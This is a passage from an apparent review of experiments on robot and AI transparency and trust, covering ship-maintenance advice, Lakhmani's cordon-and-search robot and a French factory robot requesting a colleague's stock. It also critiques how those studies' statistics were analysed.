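The experiments so far mostly added one layer of information to another. Simon, Rauffet and colleagues (2022), a French group, instead tested two disclosures separately and then together in *Trust in an Autonomous Agent for Predictive Maintenance*. They asked 39 engineering students to plan maintenance on a ship with advice from an AI system. The system proposed doing a job 30% earlier or later than scheduled. For example, if a job was due after 100 hours of use, the system would suggest 70 or 130. The student could accept the change or keep the original schedule.

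Some jobs were more critical than others; changing an oil filter, for example, matters more to the health of the equipment than cleaning a turbocharger. Each student made eight decisions and rated trust and perceived risk after each one.

Students could always see the data behind a proposal. The system also showed its reliability (always 90%), the risks of the proposal, or both. It described the risks in a short text covering the maintenance, the equipment and the team's schedule. The table shows the share of proposals students accepted.

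| What the system disclosed | Do a critical job earlier | Do a less critical job earlier | Postpone a critical job | Postpone a less critical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 90% | 100% | 95% | 68% |
| Risk | 80% | 26% | 31% | 80% |
| Both | 97% | 71% | 48% | 74% |

Students who saw only the reliability figure accepted most proposals of every kind. Those who saw only the risks were much more selective. They usually agreed to bring a critical job forward or postpone a minor one, which both look prudent, but usually refused to postpone a critical job or bring a minor one forward. When students saw both the reliability figure and the risks, their acceptance rate fell between the other two rates in three of the four cases. Simon and colleagues suggest that students used both pieces of information, but they presented these percentages as preliminary, without significance tests.

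The group later analysed the ratings, separating trust in the signal (the system's message) from the perceived risk of acting on it. Trust was higher and perceived risk was lower when only reliability was disclosed than in either condition that disclosed risk. The odds ratios below compare those two conditions with reliability alone, so a value below 1 means high ratings were less likely when risk was disclosed.

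| Compared with disclosing reliability alone | Trust in the signal | Perceived risk |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing both | 0.39 | 4.73 |
| Disclosing risk alone | 0.26 | 6.02 |

All four differences were statistically significant. When the agent disclosed only reliability, the odds of a higher trust rating were about 2.6 times as great as when it disclosed both reliability and risk, and 3.8 times as great as when it disclosed only risk (these figures are the inverses of those in the first column).

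Students reported more trust and less risk when they accepted a proposal than when they refused one. Their general enthusiasm for technology and willingness to trust it made no detectable difference. They rated trust and risk after deciding, so some may have rated a proposal as safe because they had just accepted it.

The experiment had no condition in which the system disclosed neither reliability nor risk. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the reliability figure raised trust, the risk information lowered it, or both, nor can they calculate an interaction between the two disclosures.

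It is also unclear whether the students who accepted less made better decisions. Simon and colleagues conclude that information about risk did more to create appropriate trust, but they report only how often students accepted proposals, not how often accepting was the right decision. Students who saw only the risks accepted about 54% of proposals, based on an average of the four figures in the table. If the system was right 90% of the time, they must have refused at least 36 sound proposals in every 100. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable if a rare mistake could have had serious consequences.

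Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) give a fuller analysis in *Effects of agent transparency and situation criticality upon human-autonomy trust*, where they call the two disclosures "analytical uncertainty" and "environmental projections". Trust predicted whether people accepted a proposal, and perceived risk altered the effect of trust. The effects of transparency also depended on how critical the situation was. People complied less when the system disclosed its projections in a highly critical situation.

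The group's earlier analysis found no effect of job criticality on trust in the signal and, counterintuitively, found that perceived risk was higher for moderately critical jobs than for highly critical ones (odds ratio 3.21). The 2024 paper reports that criticality influenced both trust and perceived risk. Either result shows that a disclosure can work differently in different situations, which is a separate matter from whether two disclosures affect each other.

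Both disclosures in this experiment were robot-to-human transparency. In Lyons's scheme, the system's reliability belongs to the task model, which covers a machine's capabilities and mistakes, while the risks fall largely under the environment model. Simon and colleagues point out that Chen's scheme puts both at level 3. The system came closest to mentioning people when it described how moving a job would affect the team's schedule, but it did not say who should do the work or whether the student seemed overloaded. The same group's factory experiment, described later, did include information about a human colleague's workload.

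Information about the human may not work the same way as information about the machine. Glawe and colleagues describe an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which a delivery robot displayed either its own intended path or the path it predicted a pedestrian would take. People felt more in control of their actions when they saw the robot's path and less in control when they saw their own predicted path. The two displays were similar in form, but seeing their own predicted path may have made people feel that the robot was directing them.

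### Reviews and recent experiments

Reviewers broadly agree that robot-to-human transparency can help, but not on how reliably. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 controlled experiments, and Pharmer and colleagues cite it as evidence that transparency generally helps people and machines work together. They also summarise a meta-analysis (a study that pools results statistically) by Sargent and colleagues, who found a large improvement in accuracy and a medium improvement in speed. Transparency also increased situation awareness and made people depend more on the automation.

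Rajabiyazdi, at the University of Toronto, reached a more cautious result in 2023. One of Rajabiyazdi's meta-analyses pooled ten studies and could not establish that transparency improves performance on average. There may still be a real benefit, because ten studies with varied results cannot rule one out. The reviewers also pooled different kinds of information. Sargent's analysis covered displays of raw data, statements of confidence and advance instruction about how an aid works, and there is no reason to expect them all to help equally.

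Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments on a task much like Mercado's, in which people use automated advice to choose between unmanned vehicles. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* based its sample size on an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, taken from the team's earlier studies. That is a small to medium gain in accuracy, well below the large effect in Sargent's meta-analysis.

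People in these experiments generally benefited from more transparency. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, they made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) reports the same benefits. Some participants in that study also received feedback designed to calibrate their trust, but the feedback did not make them more accurate or increase the benefit of transparency.

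The effect on trust is less consistent. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people with the more transparent aid took 13.5 seconds to reach a correct decision, compared with 18 seconds for the others, and reported slightly less workload. They did not trust the aid more, because trust depended on whether it was reliable, as in the Army experiment.

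Statements of confidence have done less well than explanations. They brought no benefit in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* or in the second experiment by Pharmer and colleagues, both described earlier. This is consistent with Mercado's result, because a general level of confidence is different from a specific doubt. An operator who learns that fog could slow a vehicle can check this against the mission's deadline, but she cannot do the same with "somewhat confident".

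*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) reports that extra information about a problem improved performance only when the system also recommended an answer. People who received no recommendation studied the information more closely but performed no better.

*Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, published in December 2025, describes an experiment that varied whether a robot explained its behaviour, whether people could easily read its intentions, and whether its actions were predictable. Each of the three increased people's trust in the robot's performance and their acceptance of it, and the researchers found no interaction among them. This does not contradict the result on recommendations, because trust and task performance are different outcomes.

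*Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, a Delft thesis by Verhagen, reports that the effects of transparency and explanations vary with how much the human and the agent depend on each other. There was early evidence that people calibrate their trust better when they carry out actions jointly with the agent. Results from the planning experiments, where one person mostly accepts or rejects advice, may therefore not apply to a robot that shares physical work.

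The 2025 experiments support the earlier finding that explanations can help people use good advice and reject bad advice. The 2026 results in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* are less encouraging, since the model's assistance helped mainly on questions the model had already answered correctly. Mercado's participants, by contrast, improved most at rejecting the agent's mistakes, but they could check its plan against separate intelligence messages.

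## A search robot that also reported its prediction of the soldier's decisions

A robot that explains itself could also tell its human partner its estimate of how she is making decisions. Lakhmani (2019) tested this addition in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, a doctoral project at the University of Central Florida funded by the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants guarded the outside of a building while a simulated robot searched the inside. In half of the trials, the robot also asked them questions.

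The information about participants' own decisions made no reliable difference by itself. Having to answer the questions made participants identify slightly fewer people and vehicles correctly, but only when the robot's display described the robot alone.

### The task and the displays

In this kind of operation, which soldiers call a cordon and search, some soldiers seal off an area while others search it. Participants sat in front of two monitors. The left one showed the building and its surroundings from a soldier's point of view, with six buttons for reporting a person, a dangerous person, a vehicle, a dangerous vehicle, an obstacle that blocked the view, or an intruder approaching the building. The robot chased away any intruders who got in.

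The robot's monitor, on the right, showed a map, the robot's camera view, messages from command and a small panel of icons. As the robot searched, it found things such as a weapons cache or a bomb, which changed its goals and the outcomes it predicted.

Lakhmani compared two versions of the icon panel. The robot-only display had three icons, which showed the robot's current goal, its reasoning and the outcome it expected. The combined display added three matching icons for the robot's estimate of the participant's goal, reasoning and likely outcome. The idea came from the 2018 revision of SAT, which Lakhmani co-wrote.

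Lakhmani also varied whether the robot asked questions. In the one-way trials, the robot only reported. In the two-way trials, it also asked the participant for her current priority at each event, and she clicked either "information flow" or "robot safety". The question temporarily replaced the messages from command. Lakhmani was interested in continuous exchange, like that in conversation, but used separate questions because continuous exchange was not yet feasible with the robot.

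The three additional icons count as robot-of-human transparency, but they did not show whether participants seemed tired or overloaded, or which jobs were theirs. They were also never wrong, because Lakhmani designed the robot not to misjudge the participant's reasoning. They were like a note on the packing robot's screen that the packer was working on the noon orders. She would already know this, and would have little reason to look at the note unless it might be wrong.

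### Participants and measures

Lakhmani recruited 49 people and analysed the results of 40, after excluding six because of equipment or experimenter errors, one who gave incomplete information and two outliers. They were 21 years old on average, and most had some college education. Few knew much about robots. All had to pass tests on the task before starting.

Each participant completed all four combinations of display and communication, in varying order. Comparing people with themselves reduces the effect of differences in skill between participants. A trial took about six minutes, not counting interruptions, and contained 28 events to identify. Lakhmani counted correct identifications, wrong button presses, and misses, in which the participant pressed nothing for six seconds. Reaction time was the median time a participant took to press the correct button.

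The simulation paused five times in each trial, with the screens blank, for ten questions about the situation, such as what the robot had found and what its priority was. After each trial, participants completed the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100, and questionnaires on trust and their impressions of the robot.

| Average result | Robot-only display, no questions | Robot-only display, questions | Combined display, no questions | Combined display, questions |
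|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications (out of 28) | 27.30 | 26.28 | 26.58 | 26.70 |
| Misses | 0.58 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Wrong button presses | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Median reaction time | 1.88 s | 1.86 s | 1.88 s | 1.98 s |
| Situation awareness (answers correct) | 66.4% | 67.0% | 67.4% | 66.9% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 43.7 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 47.3 |

The table leaves out trust because the dissertation's table of trust scores repeats the same values in several rows, which suggests a copying error. The statistical tests below include trust. Each cell gives F, which compares the size of a difference with the variation in people's results, and p, the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

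| Measure | Effect of adding information about the human | Effect of asking questions | Interaction of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications | 0.52 (p = 0.48) | 5.55 (p = 0.02) | 3.97 (p = 0.05) |
| Misses | 1.06 (p = 0.39) | 4.37 (p = 0.04) | 3.08 (p = 0.09) |
| Wrong button presses | 0.02 (p = 0.89) | 2.27 (p = 0.14) | 2.94 (p = 0.09) |
| Reaction time | 2.01 (p = 0.16) | 1.45 (p = 0.24) | 1.45 (p = 0.24) |
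| Situation awareness | 0.15 (p = 0.70) | 0.00 (p = 0.99) | 0.22 (p = 0.64) |
| Workload | 3.29 (p = 0.08) | 1.02 (p = 0.32) | 2.42 (p = 0.13) |
| Trust | 2.84 (p = 0.10) | 1.27 (p = 0.27) | 0.68 (p = 0.42) |

### Mostly null results

Participants made 26.94 correct identifications on average when the robot asked no questions and 26.49 when it did. Misses rose from 0.84 to 1.15. These differences are statistically significant but small, at less than half an event per trial. The task was also easy, with participants getting between 94% and 98% of events right in every condition, which left little room for any display to improve their performance.

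Adding information about the human had no statistically significant effect on any measure. Lakhmani had expected it to improve performance, situation awareness and trust, and to raise workload. Workload was 2.7 points higher with the combined display, but this difference could be due to chance.

The situation awareness questions that tested whether participants understood what was going on give weak evidence of a benefit. Participants answered 76.6% of these correctly with the combined display and 72.1% with the robot-only display (p = 0.07). But one of the three questions of this type asked for the participant's own priority, which the additional icons showed, so some participants may have just remembered the icon.

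Lakhmani mentions a similar hint for questions about what would happen next, but it is probably a mistake. The dissertation gives identical statistical test results for both types of question, even though average scores on the questions about the future differed by only 0.3 percentage points between displays. Participants found these questions much harder and got only about 43% right with either display.

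The trust result is weaker evidence than it looks because the questionnaire printed in the dissertation measures trust in automation in general. It uses statements such as "Automated systems are dependable" and has no statements about the robot in the trial. Participants could have come to trust one robot more than another without changing their answers. They also never had to accept or refuse a recommendation, so the experiment did not measure compliance or trust calibration.

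### An interaction, but between different things

When the display described only the robot, questions reduced correct identifications by 1.03 per trial. About two thirds of this loss came from additional misses and the rest from wrong button presses. With the combined display, participants did very slightly better when the robot asked questions, by 0.13. The interaction formula from the first section, applied to the unrounded averages, gives:

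26.700 − 26.575 − 26.275 + 27.300 = 1.15

Separate costs for the icons and the questions would have left participants facing both with about 25.55 correct identifications, rather than 26.70.

The evidence for this interaction is borderline. Lakhmani treats it as significant at p = 0.05, but F was 3.97, and with 40 participants it has to reach about 4.09. The p-value is about 0.053. Lakhmani also tested for the interaction on 14 other measures, including the separate types of situation awareness question and five ratings of the robot, and found it on none of them. With 15 tests, one result this strong could easily occur by chance.

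Lakhmani, Wright and colleagues (2019) report the same pattern in the conference paper *Exploring the Effect of Communication Patterns and Transparency on Performance*. The paper appears to draw on the same experiment, so it does not count as a replication.

If the interaction is real, it is between the additional information about the human and the robot's questions, not between robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency. Every participant always saw the icons about the robot, so Lakhmani had no condition with only information about the human and no condition without either kind of information. A fully crossed design would need both conditions.

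The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding reports about the human partner to a robot that already explains itself. In the trials without questions, this addition lowered correct identifications by 0.73. Lakhmani's results don't show whether the two kinds of transparency have effects that simply add up or whether they interfere with each other. The effects add up if the icons about the human would also lower correct identifications by 0.73 on an otherwise empty panel, and the two kinds interfere if those icons would have no effect there.

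The combined display also had six icons instead of three, so it differed from the robot-only display in the amount of information as well as its subject. In their conference paper, Lakhmani and colleagues refer to this difference in amount when they describe the robot-only display as giving "less transparency information". A robot-only display with three more icons would have helped to show whether the amount of information or its subject explained the results.

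### Did the icons take up attention?

Lakhmani explains the results with "communication overhead", an idea from research on human teams that sharing information takes time and attention away from the work. On this account, participants using the robot-only display did best when the robot asked them nothing. The icons about the human took some attention whether or not the robot asked anything, so asking nothing was no longer an advantage.

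This explanation fits part of the data. Without questions, misses nearly doubled, from 0.58 to 1.10, when the extra icons were present. But if the icons and the questions both took up attention, participants who had both should have done worst, and they did not. Perhaps they ignored the icons while answering questions, but Lakhmani did not track where they looked.

Lakhmani also suggests that participants looked at the additional icons only occasionally, since they already knew their own status. That would help explain why the icons had no clear effect on trust or situation awareness. It less easily explains why participants made 0.73 fewer identifications with the icons, a drop not far below the 1.03 from answering questions on a separate screen.

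Lakhmani proposes that questions delayed some responses so long that they became misses. Reaction times neither confirm this nor rule it out. Typical responses took about 1.9 seconds, well within the six-second limit, so only an occasional long distraction could have delayed a response enough, and a median would not reveal one or two of these in a trial. Workload ratings do not support the proposal either, because they were lowest in the condition where participants made the most mistakes, though the differences could be due to chance.

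Another possibility is that the icons helped participants answer the robot's questions. The robot asked for the participant's priority while the combined display showed the robot's prediction of it, which was always correct. She could check the icon, click the matching answer and return to watching the street. With the robot-only display, she had to work out the answer herself.

Lakhmani had predicted that participants would make the most errors when the robot asked questions and described only itself. According to the dissertation, the results contradicted this prediction. On average, however, that condition had the fewest correct identifications, the most misses and the most wrong button presses. The prediction doesn't explain why the icons seemed to worsen performance when the robot asked no questions.

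The icons may have distracted participants in one case and helped them in the other, or the pattern may be noise. Lakhmani does not report separate tests of these individual differences, or how quickly or accurately participants answered the robot. Response times could have helped test the second explanation, since participants should have answered faster with the combined display.

### A robot that has the last word

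An Army follow-up supports the more general idea that exchanging messages takes time from other work. In *Bidirectional Communications in Human–Agent Teaming*, Wright, Lakhmani and colleagues (2022) gave 32 participants a similar job. Whenever a person entered the guarded area, the robot asked whether it had correctly identified the person and what they were doing. The participant could confirm this or choose one of three corrections. Unlike the robot in Lakhmani's experiment, this one was sometimes wrong.

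Fifteen participants worked with a "directive" robot, which said nothing after they answered. The other 17 worked with a "non-directive" robot, which said whether it agreed. Each participant did one trial in light traffic, where a new person or vehicle appeared about every ten seconds, and one in heavy traffic, where they appeared about every five seconds.

The robot's additional reply did the most harm when participants were busy. In heavy traffic, the non-directive group took 6.0 seconds to identify a dangerous person, compared with 4.0 seconds for the directive group. In light traffic, the two groups were about equally fast. The non-directive group correctly identified 58.8% of the people in the area and the directive group 73.0%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Communication style did not affect how many suspicious vehicles participants correctly identified, a task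 that took only a glance.

Wright and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the amount of work participants had to do in a fixed time, not the style of communication. This reading is reasonable, but the groups were small and the tests had little power to detect real differences. Wright and colleagues therefore relied on effect sizes instead of statistical significance to interpret the identification results. The report also gives two different figures for the non-directive group's accuracy at identifying people in heavy traffic, 49.4% in one passage and 60.0% in another.

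The time participants took to answer the robot in the follow-up, between 3.6 and 4.0 seconds on average, helps explain the misses in Lakhmani's study. Lakhmani's question was simpler and probably took less time, but anyone who spent even half that long on the other monitor would have lost about a third of the six seconds allowed for an identification.

In the follow-up, Wright and colleagues could not test whether information about the human added to the burden or eased it, because both groups saw icons about the robot and about themselves throughout. The style of communication did not affect trust or situation awareness, which had also been unaffected in the earlier study. The trust questionnaire was better suited to the purpose, because it asked about "the system" and covered each stage of its work separately.

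Participants' overall workload ratings were also similar in the two groups, but eye tracking showed longer blinks in the non-directive group, which Wright and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater mental workload. They suggest that feedback from the robot made participants feel more competent, so the additional work seemed lighter than it was. If so, self-ratings could miss some of the workload added by a robot that communicates a lot.

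### One-way reports or two-way exchange?

Participants in Lakhmani's experiment preferred the robot that asked questions, even though they performed slightly worse with it. On five-point scales, they rated it as more intelligent (3.91 vs. 3.67), more likeable (3.33 vs. 3.14) and more animate, or lifelike (2.87 vs. 2.67). Lakhmani had told them they were working with a different robot in each trial. Information about the human had no significant effect on any of these ratings.

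In the conference paper on performance, participants missed more targets with the robot that asked questions, yet Wright and colleagues later cited the paper as evidence that two-way communication is better than one-way. The favourable results for two-way communication concern what people thought of the robot.

Lakhmani's experiment measured the burden of an exchange without most of its potential benefit. The robot already had correct information about the participants, and the simulation followed a script, so their answers could not improve the outcome. The results therefore don't show that robots should avoid asking questions. A packing robot that asks whether the noon orders still come first will interrupt the packer, but her answer could stop it from taking a part she needs.

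The practical problem is deciding which questions are worth the interruption. Because too much communication can degrade performance, *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) proposes a computational framework for a robot to decide whether and when to communicate. Lakhmani suggests making each exchange less demanding, for example by letting people answer aloud or by moving the question closer to where they are already looking.

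Lakhmani recommends making the icons about the human more useful to the task or drawing attention to them only when they matter. They would matter, for example, when the robot has misread its partner. Neither experiment tested what happens if the robot shows nothing about the human until then.

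## A factory robot that reported its own limits and a colleague's workload

In a French experiment on filling customer orders, a robot asked a supervisor for stock that belonged to a human colleague. Simon, Guérin and colleagues (2023), in *How Humans Comply With a (Potentially) Faulty Robot*, independently varied whether the robot disclosed a gap in its own knowledge (robot-to-human transparency) and what it reported about the colleague's workload (robot-of-human transparency). Lakhmani could not separate the two because the search robot described itself in every trial.

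Students accepted far fewer requests when the robot reported that the colleague was the busier of the two. The researchers also concluded that the two disclosures interacted, but the comparisons they cite change both disclosures at once, and the same figures could arise without any interaction.

### The HUMANISM project

The experiment came out of HUMANISM, a project on keeping people in control of factories whose machines organise some of their own work. The French national research agency (ANR) contributed 310,348 euros over 42 months from November 2017, according to its online summary, *HUman-MAchines CooperatioN for flexIble production SysteMs*. Laboratories in Brittany, Reims and Valenciennes took part.

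Machines that organise themselves can behave in ways nobody planned, and a supervisor must understand that behaviour before deciding whether to step in. The project team set out to design aids for such supervisors and try them on three systems: a cobot, a group of automated vehicles that carry goods around a site, and a group of "intelligent products" that help direct their own manufacture. UPHF's *HUMANISM*, a page from the partner university in Valenciennes, notes that the three differ in how closely people work with them, how predictable they are and how well they can communicate.

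The project's coordinator, in a summary, lists among its main lessons the need to identify an autonomous system's limits and to consider how the system makes itself transparent to people. The order-filling experiment addresses both. Rauffet, who worked on the experiment, cites HUMANISM as the basis for asking which combination of robot-to-human and robot-of-human transparency is best.

### The robot's request

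The robot and its human colleague each filled orders at their own workstation. They used the same products, which a looped conveyor brought from a central warehouse. Sometimes the robot warned that it might run out of a product and asked for some of the colleague's supply. The students played the team's supervisor and decided whether to approve each transfer.

Some of these requests were not worth granting. The robot checked only its own stock, not the warehouse's, a limitation the researchers call myopia. If the warehouse held plenty of the product, the transfer would needlessly take stock from the colleague. Nobody told the students how often the robot was right.

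The robot's message came in six versions.

| Condition | What the robot disclosed about itself | What it reported about the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It may run out of stock | Nothing |
| 2 | It may run out of stock | Less busy than the robot |
| 3 | It may run out of stock | Busier than the robot |
| 4 | It may run out of stock and has not checked the warehouse | Nothing |
| 5 | It may run out of stock and has not checked the warehouse | Less busy than the robot |
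| 6 | It may run out of stock and has not checked the warehouse | Busier than the robot |

Students in the first three conditions could easily have assumed that the robot had checked the warehouse, while those in the other three knew it had not. The researchers place the reports about the colleague at Chen's level 1, the warning about stock at level 2 because it gives the reason for the request, and the admission about the warehouse at level 3.

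Even the least informative robot therefore explained why it needed the stock. The experiment varied robot-to-human transparency only by including or omitting the robot's caveat that it had not checked the warehouse. Any interaction would show that the effect of the workload report depended on this caveat, but not what happens when a robot that explains nothing starts to report on people.

The workload reports also give the supervisor information about the robot, because "busier than the robot" compares two workloads. A supervisor who reads that the colleague is less busy than the robot might approve the transfer because the colleague has time to spare, or because the robot is under pressure. A report on the colleague alone, such as "six orders waiting", would have avoided this ambiguity.

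The researchers add that the request could disrupt the colleague's work when they were busier. If the robot said this, condition 3 included a prediction as well as a fact, and the two workload reports differed in both depth and content.

### Participants and measures

The participants were 53 engineering students, 36 men and 17 women, with an average age of 21. Each student responded to repeated requests that varied in transparency, and the researchers recorded whether the student accepted each one.

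A questionnaire based partly on work by Lyons measured students' trust in the signal and how understandable and reliable they found the robot. Students completed it at the start and after each request. Other questionnaires measured how risky the situation seemed and how much mental effort it took.

Two more questionnaires asked about attitudes the students brought with them: how much they enjoyed engaging with technology, and how readily they trusted it.

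### The main results

In the clearest result, the odds that a student would accept a request were 8.47 times as high when the robot reported nothing about the colleague as when it reported that the colleague was busier (p < 0.001).

Suppose students accepted 60% of requests when they knew nothing about the colleague's workload. The odds would be 1.5, and dividing by 8.47 gives about 0.18, or an acceptance rate of 15%. If they had started at 90%, acceptance would have fallen to about 52%, which is also a large drop.

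The researchers' regression models let each student have a different general tendency to accept, so these odds ratios describe the change for an individual student. The change in the average across a varied group is usually somewhat smaller.

Students who accepted a request rated the robot as more understandable (p = 0.008) and more reliable (p = 0.004) than students who refused. They also trusted its message more (p < 0.001) and saw less risk in the situation (p = 0.038). Students' general attitudes to technology made no detectable difference to whether they accepted.

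The evidence for these associations is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which assumes that every rating is independent. The test statistics for trust exceed 50,000, which would be impossible with one rating from each of 53 students, so the researchers must have pooled hundreds of ratings. Ratings from the same student tend to be similar, and treating them as independent makes a chance difference look more convincing. This matters most for perceived risk, where the result was only just significant.

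As in the ship-maintenance study, students gave these ratings after deciding, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

According to the abstract of *How humans comply with a (potentially) faulty robot*, task performance and completion time varied with the level of transparency, but mental workload did not. The abstract does not specify which messages led to better or faster work. A longer message takes longer to read, and a reason to refuse may make a supervisor hesitate, but a supervisor who has the relevant facts may decide sooner.

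The mental workload finding is about the students, not the colleague whose workload the robot reported. It suggests that reading an extra sentence or two did not noticeably burden them. However, the eye-tracking results of Wright and colleagues suggest that ratings alone may miss a small increase in workload.

### Three kinds of trust

The French researchers had a theoretical reason to expect an interaction. They distinguish three kinds of trust that may affect whether someone follows a machine's advice:

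- Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust technology, which exists before any contact with the machine.
- Trust in the signal comes from experience with the machine, including how reliable it seems and what reasons it gives.
- Situational trust depends on the circumstances, such as the risk, the time available and the person's own workload.

Because dispositional trust did not predict acceptance, the researchers focus on the other two types of trust. The name "situational trust" is slightly misleading, since they measure it mainly through perceived risk. A supervisor may refuse to burden an overworked colleague without having lost any trust in the robot.

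They suggest that information about how the robot reached its request should affect trust in the signal, while information about the colleague's workload should affect perceived risk. They also expect perceived risk to act as a moderator, changing how strongly trust affects behaviour. For example, a supervisor might approve a request from a fairly trustworthy robot if the colleague has little to do, since a mistake would do little harm. If the colleague is struggling to keep up, the same amount of trust may not be enough.

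If this is right, the two kinds of transparency should interact. A caveat that lowers trust in the message would affect acceptance differently depending on how high the stakes seem, which the workload report would help determine.

The idea comes from research on alarms. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Handley and two colleagues, 2017) separated trust in a machine's signals from trust that all is well when it gives none. False alarms make people less willing to act on a warning, while missed problems make them less willing to relax when there is no warning. The factory supervisor had to judge only signals, because the decision did not involve the robot's failures to ask for stock.

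Chancey and Handley also proposed that trust mediates the effect of a machine's reliability on people's behaviour only if people face a clear choice and some risk. In mediation, reliability changes trust, which then changes behaviour. The supervisor had a clear choice, and the report that a colleague was busy made the risk more obvious. The French researchers draw from the proposal a related but different claim, that perceived risk changes the strength of the link between trust and behaviour.

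A direct test of that claim would check whether a one-point rise in trust has a different effect on acceptance when perceived risk is high. The experiment collected the necessary data, since students rated both trust and risk. The associations described above cannot test the claim because they look at trust and risk separately. People could accept more when they trust more and less when they see more risk, without either factor changing the effect of the other.

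The researchers instead compare messages, using the caveat to change trust and the workload report to change perceived risk. The comparison works only if each disclosure affects just one of the two, which seems unlikely. A supervisor who learns that the robot has not checked the warehouse may see more risk of disrupting the colleague needlessly. One who learns that the robot tracks the colleague's workload may trust it more, because it seems to take the whole team into account. The abstract likewise links adding robot-of-human information to both trust and perceived risk.

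The theory also divides disclosures differently from Lyons. It separates information about the quality of the advice from information about the consequences of following it. A warning that a delay could damage a ship's engine is robot-to-human transparency, but it should raise perceived risk much as a report about an overworked colleague would. Perceived risk also moderated trust in the ship-maintenance study by Simon and colleagues, where no message described anyone's workload. So even a convincing interaction in the factory experiment might reflect a general effect of high stakes rather than a specific effect of information about people.

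Simon, Rauffet and Guerin (2024) returned to the subject in *Agent Transparency as a mechanism of Trust Improvement* at a conference in Augsburg, and the work became a book chapter in 2025. "Improvement" can mean less trust as well as more, since the researchers elsewhere present transparency as a way to correct both excessive trust and unjustified suspicion.

### Did the two disclosures interact?

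The researchers support their claim of an interaction with two comparisons. Both involve condition 3, in which the robot reported that the colleague was busier and did not mention the warehouse.

In condition 5, the robot admitted that it had not checked the warehouse and reported that the colleague was less busy. The odds of acceptance were 7.29 times those in condition 3 (p < 0.01). In condition 4, the robot made the same admission but reported nothing about the colleague. The odds of acceptance were 2.5 times those in condition 3, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

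Each comparison changes the caveat and the workload report together. In the first, students were more willing to help a robot that admitted a weakness and had a less busy colleague than one that hid the weakness and had a busier colleague. The robot's candor, the colleague's lighter workload, or both could explain the difference, and the two could also have interacted. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

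Six conditions allow five independent comparisons. One describes the effect of the caveat, two describe the effects of the workload reports, and two describe the interaction between them. The researchers give three odds ratios, which are just enough to calculate the caveat and workload effects if the interaction is assumed to be zero, but not enough to test that assumption.

The table uses invented acceptance rates to illustrate the problem. The top two rows have no interaction and the bottom two have a strong one, yet both pairs reproduce all three published odds ratios, apart from rounding.

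| Invented pattern | No workload information | Colleague less busy | Colleague busier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interaction, warehouse not mentioned | 60% | 81% | 15% |
| No interaction, warehouse unchecked | 31% | 56% | 5% |
| Interaction, warehouse not mentioned | 60% | 81% | 27% |
| Interaction, warehouse unchecked | 48% | 73% | 5% |

In the top pair, learning that the colleague is busier divides the odds of acceptance by 8.47, whether or not the robot mentions the warehouse. In the bottom pair, it divides the odds by 4 when the robot does not mention the warehouse and by about 18 when the robot admits that it has not checked there. A regression on odds would average these two effects by multiplying the unrounded figures and taking the square root, which still gives 8.47.

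The two patterns would lead to different advice for designers. In the top pair, the designer can consider each disclosure separately. In the bottom pair, the combination of an unchecked warehouse and a busy colleague makes supervisors refuse much more often than the two separate effects would predict. Refusing more often might be sensible, because a needless transfer does the most harm when the colleague is busy. It might also mean that supervisors almost always refuse a sound request from an honest robot.

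Both published odds ratios use condition 3 as the baseline, so dividing 7.29 by 2.5 compares condition 5 directly with condition 4. The robot reported its limit in both conditions, and only the report about the colleague differed. The odds of acceptance were about 2.9 times as high when the robot reported a less busy colleague as when it reported nothing about the colleague. This holds whether or not there was an interaction, but the figure is uncertain because it depends on two estimates.

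If there was no interaction, the ratios also imply that admitting the limit divided the odds of acceptance by about 3.4. The caveat would then have reduced the difference between conditions 3 and 5, and the workload report alone would have produced a larger one. Admitting the limit could plausibly lower acceptance, because it gives the supervisor a reason to look elsewhere for the stock. But the estimate assumes there was no interaction, and that assumption needs testing.

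The researchers started with statistical models that contained both kinds of transparency and the interaction between them, then removed terms one at a time. They chose which terms to remove using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. This fairly lenient criterion could keep an interaction between the two versions of the caveat and the three versions of the workload report even with a p-value of about 0.13, so the interaction's presence in the final model would be weak evidence by itself.

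Settling this would require the interaction terms and their margins of error. For a busier colleague, for example, the term would be the effect of the workload report when the robot admitted its limit, divided by its effect when the robot did not. That ratio would be 1 in the top pair of the table and about 4.5 in the bottom pair. The journal article's abstract gives no such figure. It describes the study as exploratory and reports that adding robot-of-human transparency "changes human compliance with the agent and moderates both trust and risk perception".

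"Moderates" could refer to an interaction, or it could mean only that trust and perceived risk changed. The factory experiment's design allows a test for an interaction because it crosses the caveat with the workload report, but the published contrasts do not include that test.

### What the workload report changed

The experiment shows that people respond strongly to a colleague being busy, but it does not separate this from the effect of a robot disclosing it. The robot's report gave the supervisor a good reason to refuse, and she might have refused just as often if she had looked across the factory floor and seen orders piling up.

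Good news also makes people more likely to accept a request and bad news makes them less likely to, so whether disclosure raises or lowers compliance overall depends on how often each occurs. In the first row of the invented table, students accept 60% of requests when the robot reports nothing. If the colleague is busier half the time, they would accept 48% of requests from a robot that always reports the workload (the average of 81% and 15%). If the colleague is busier only a quarter of the time, they would accept about 65%.

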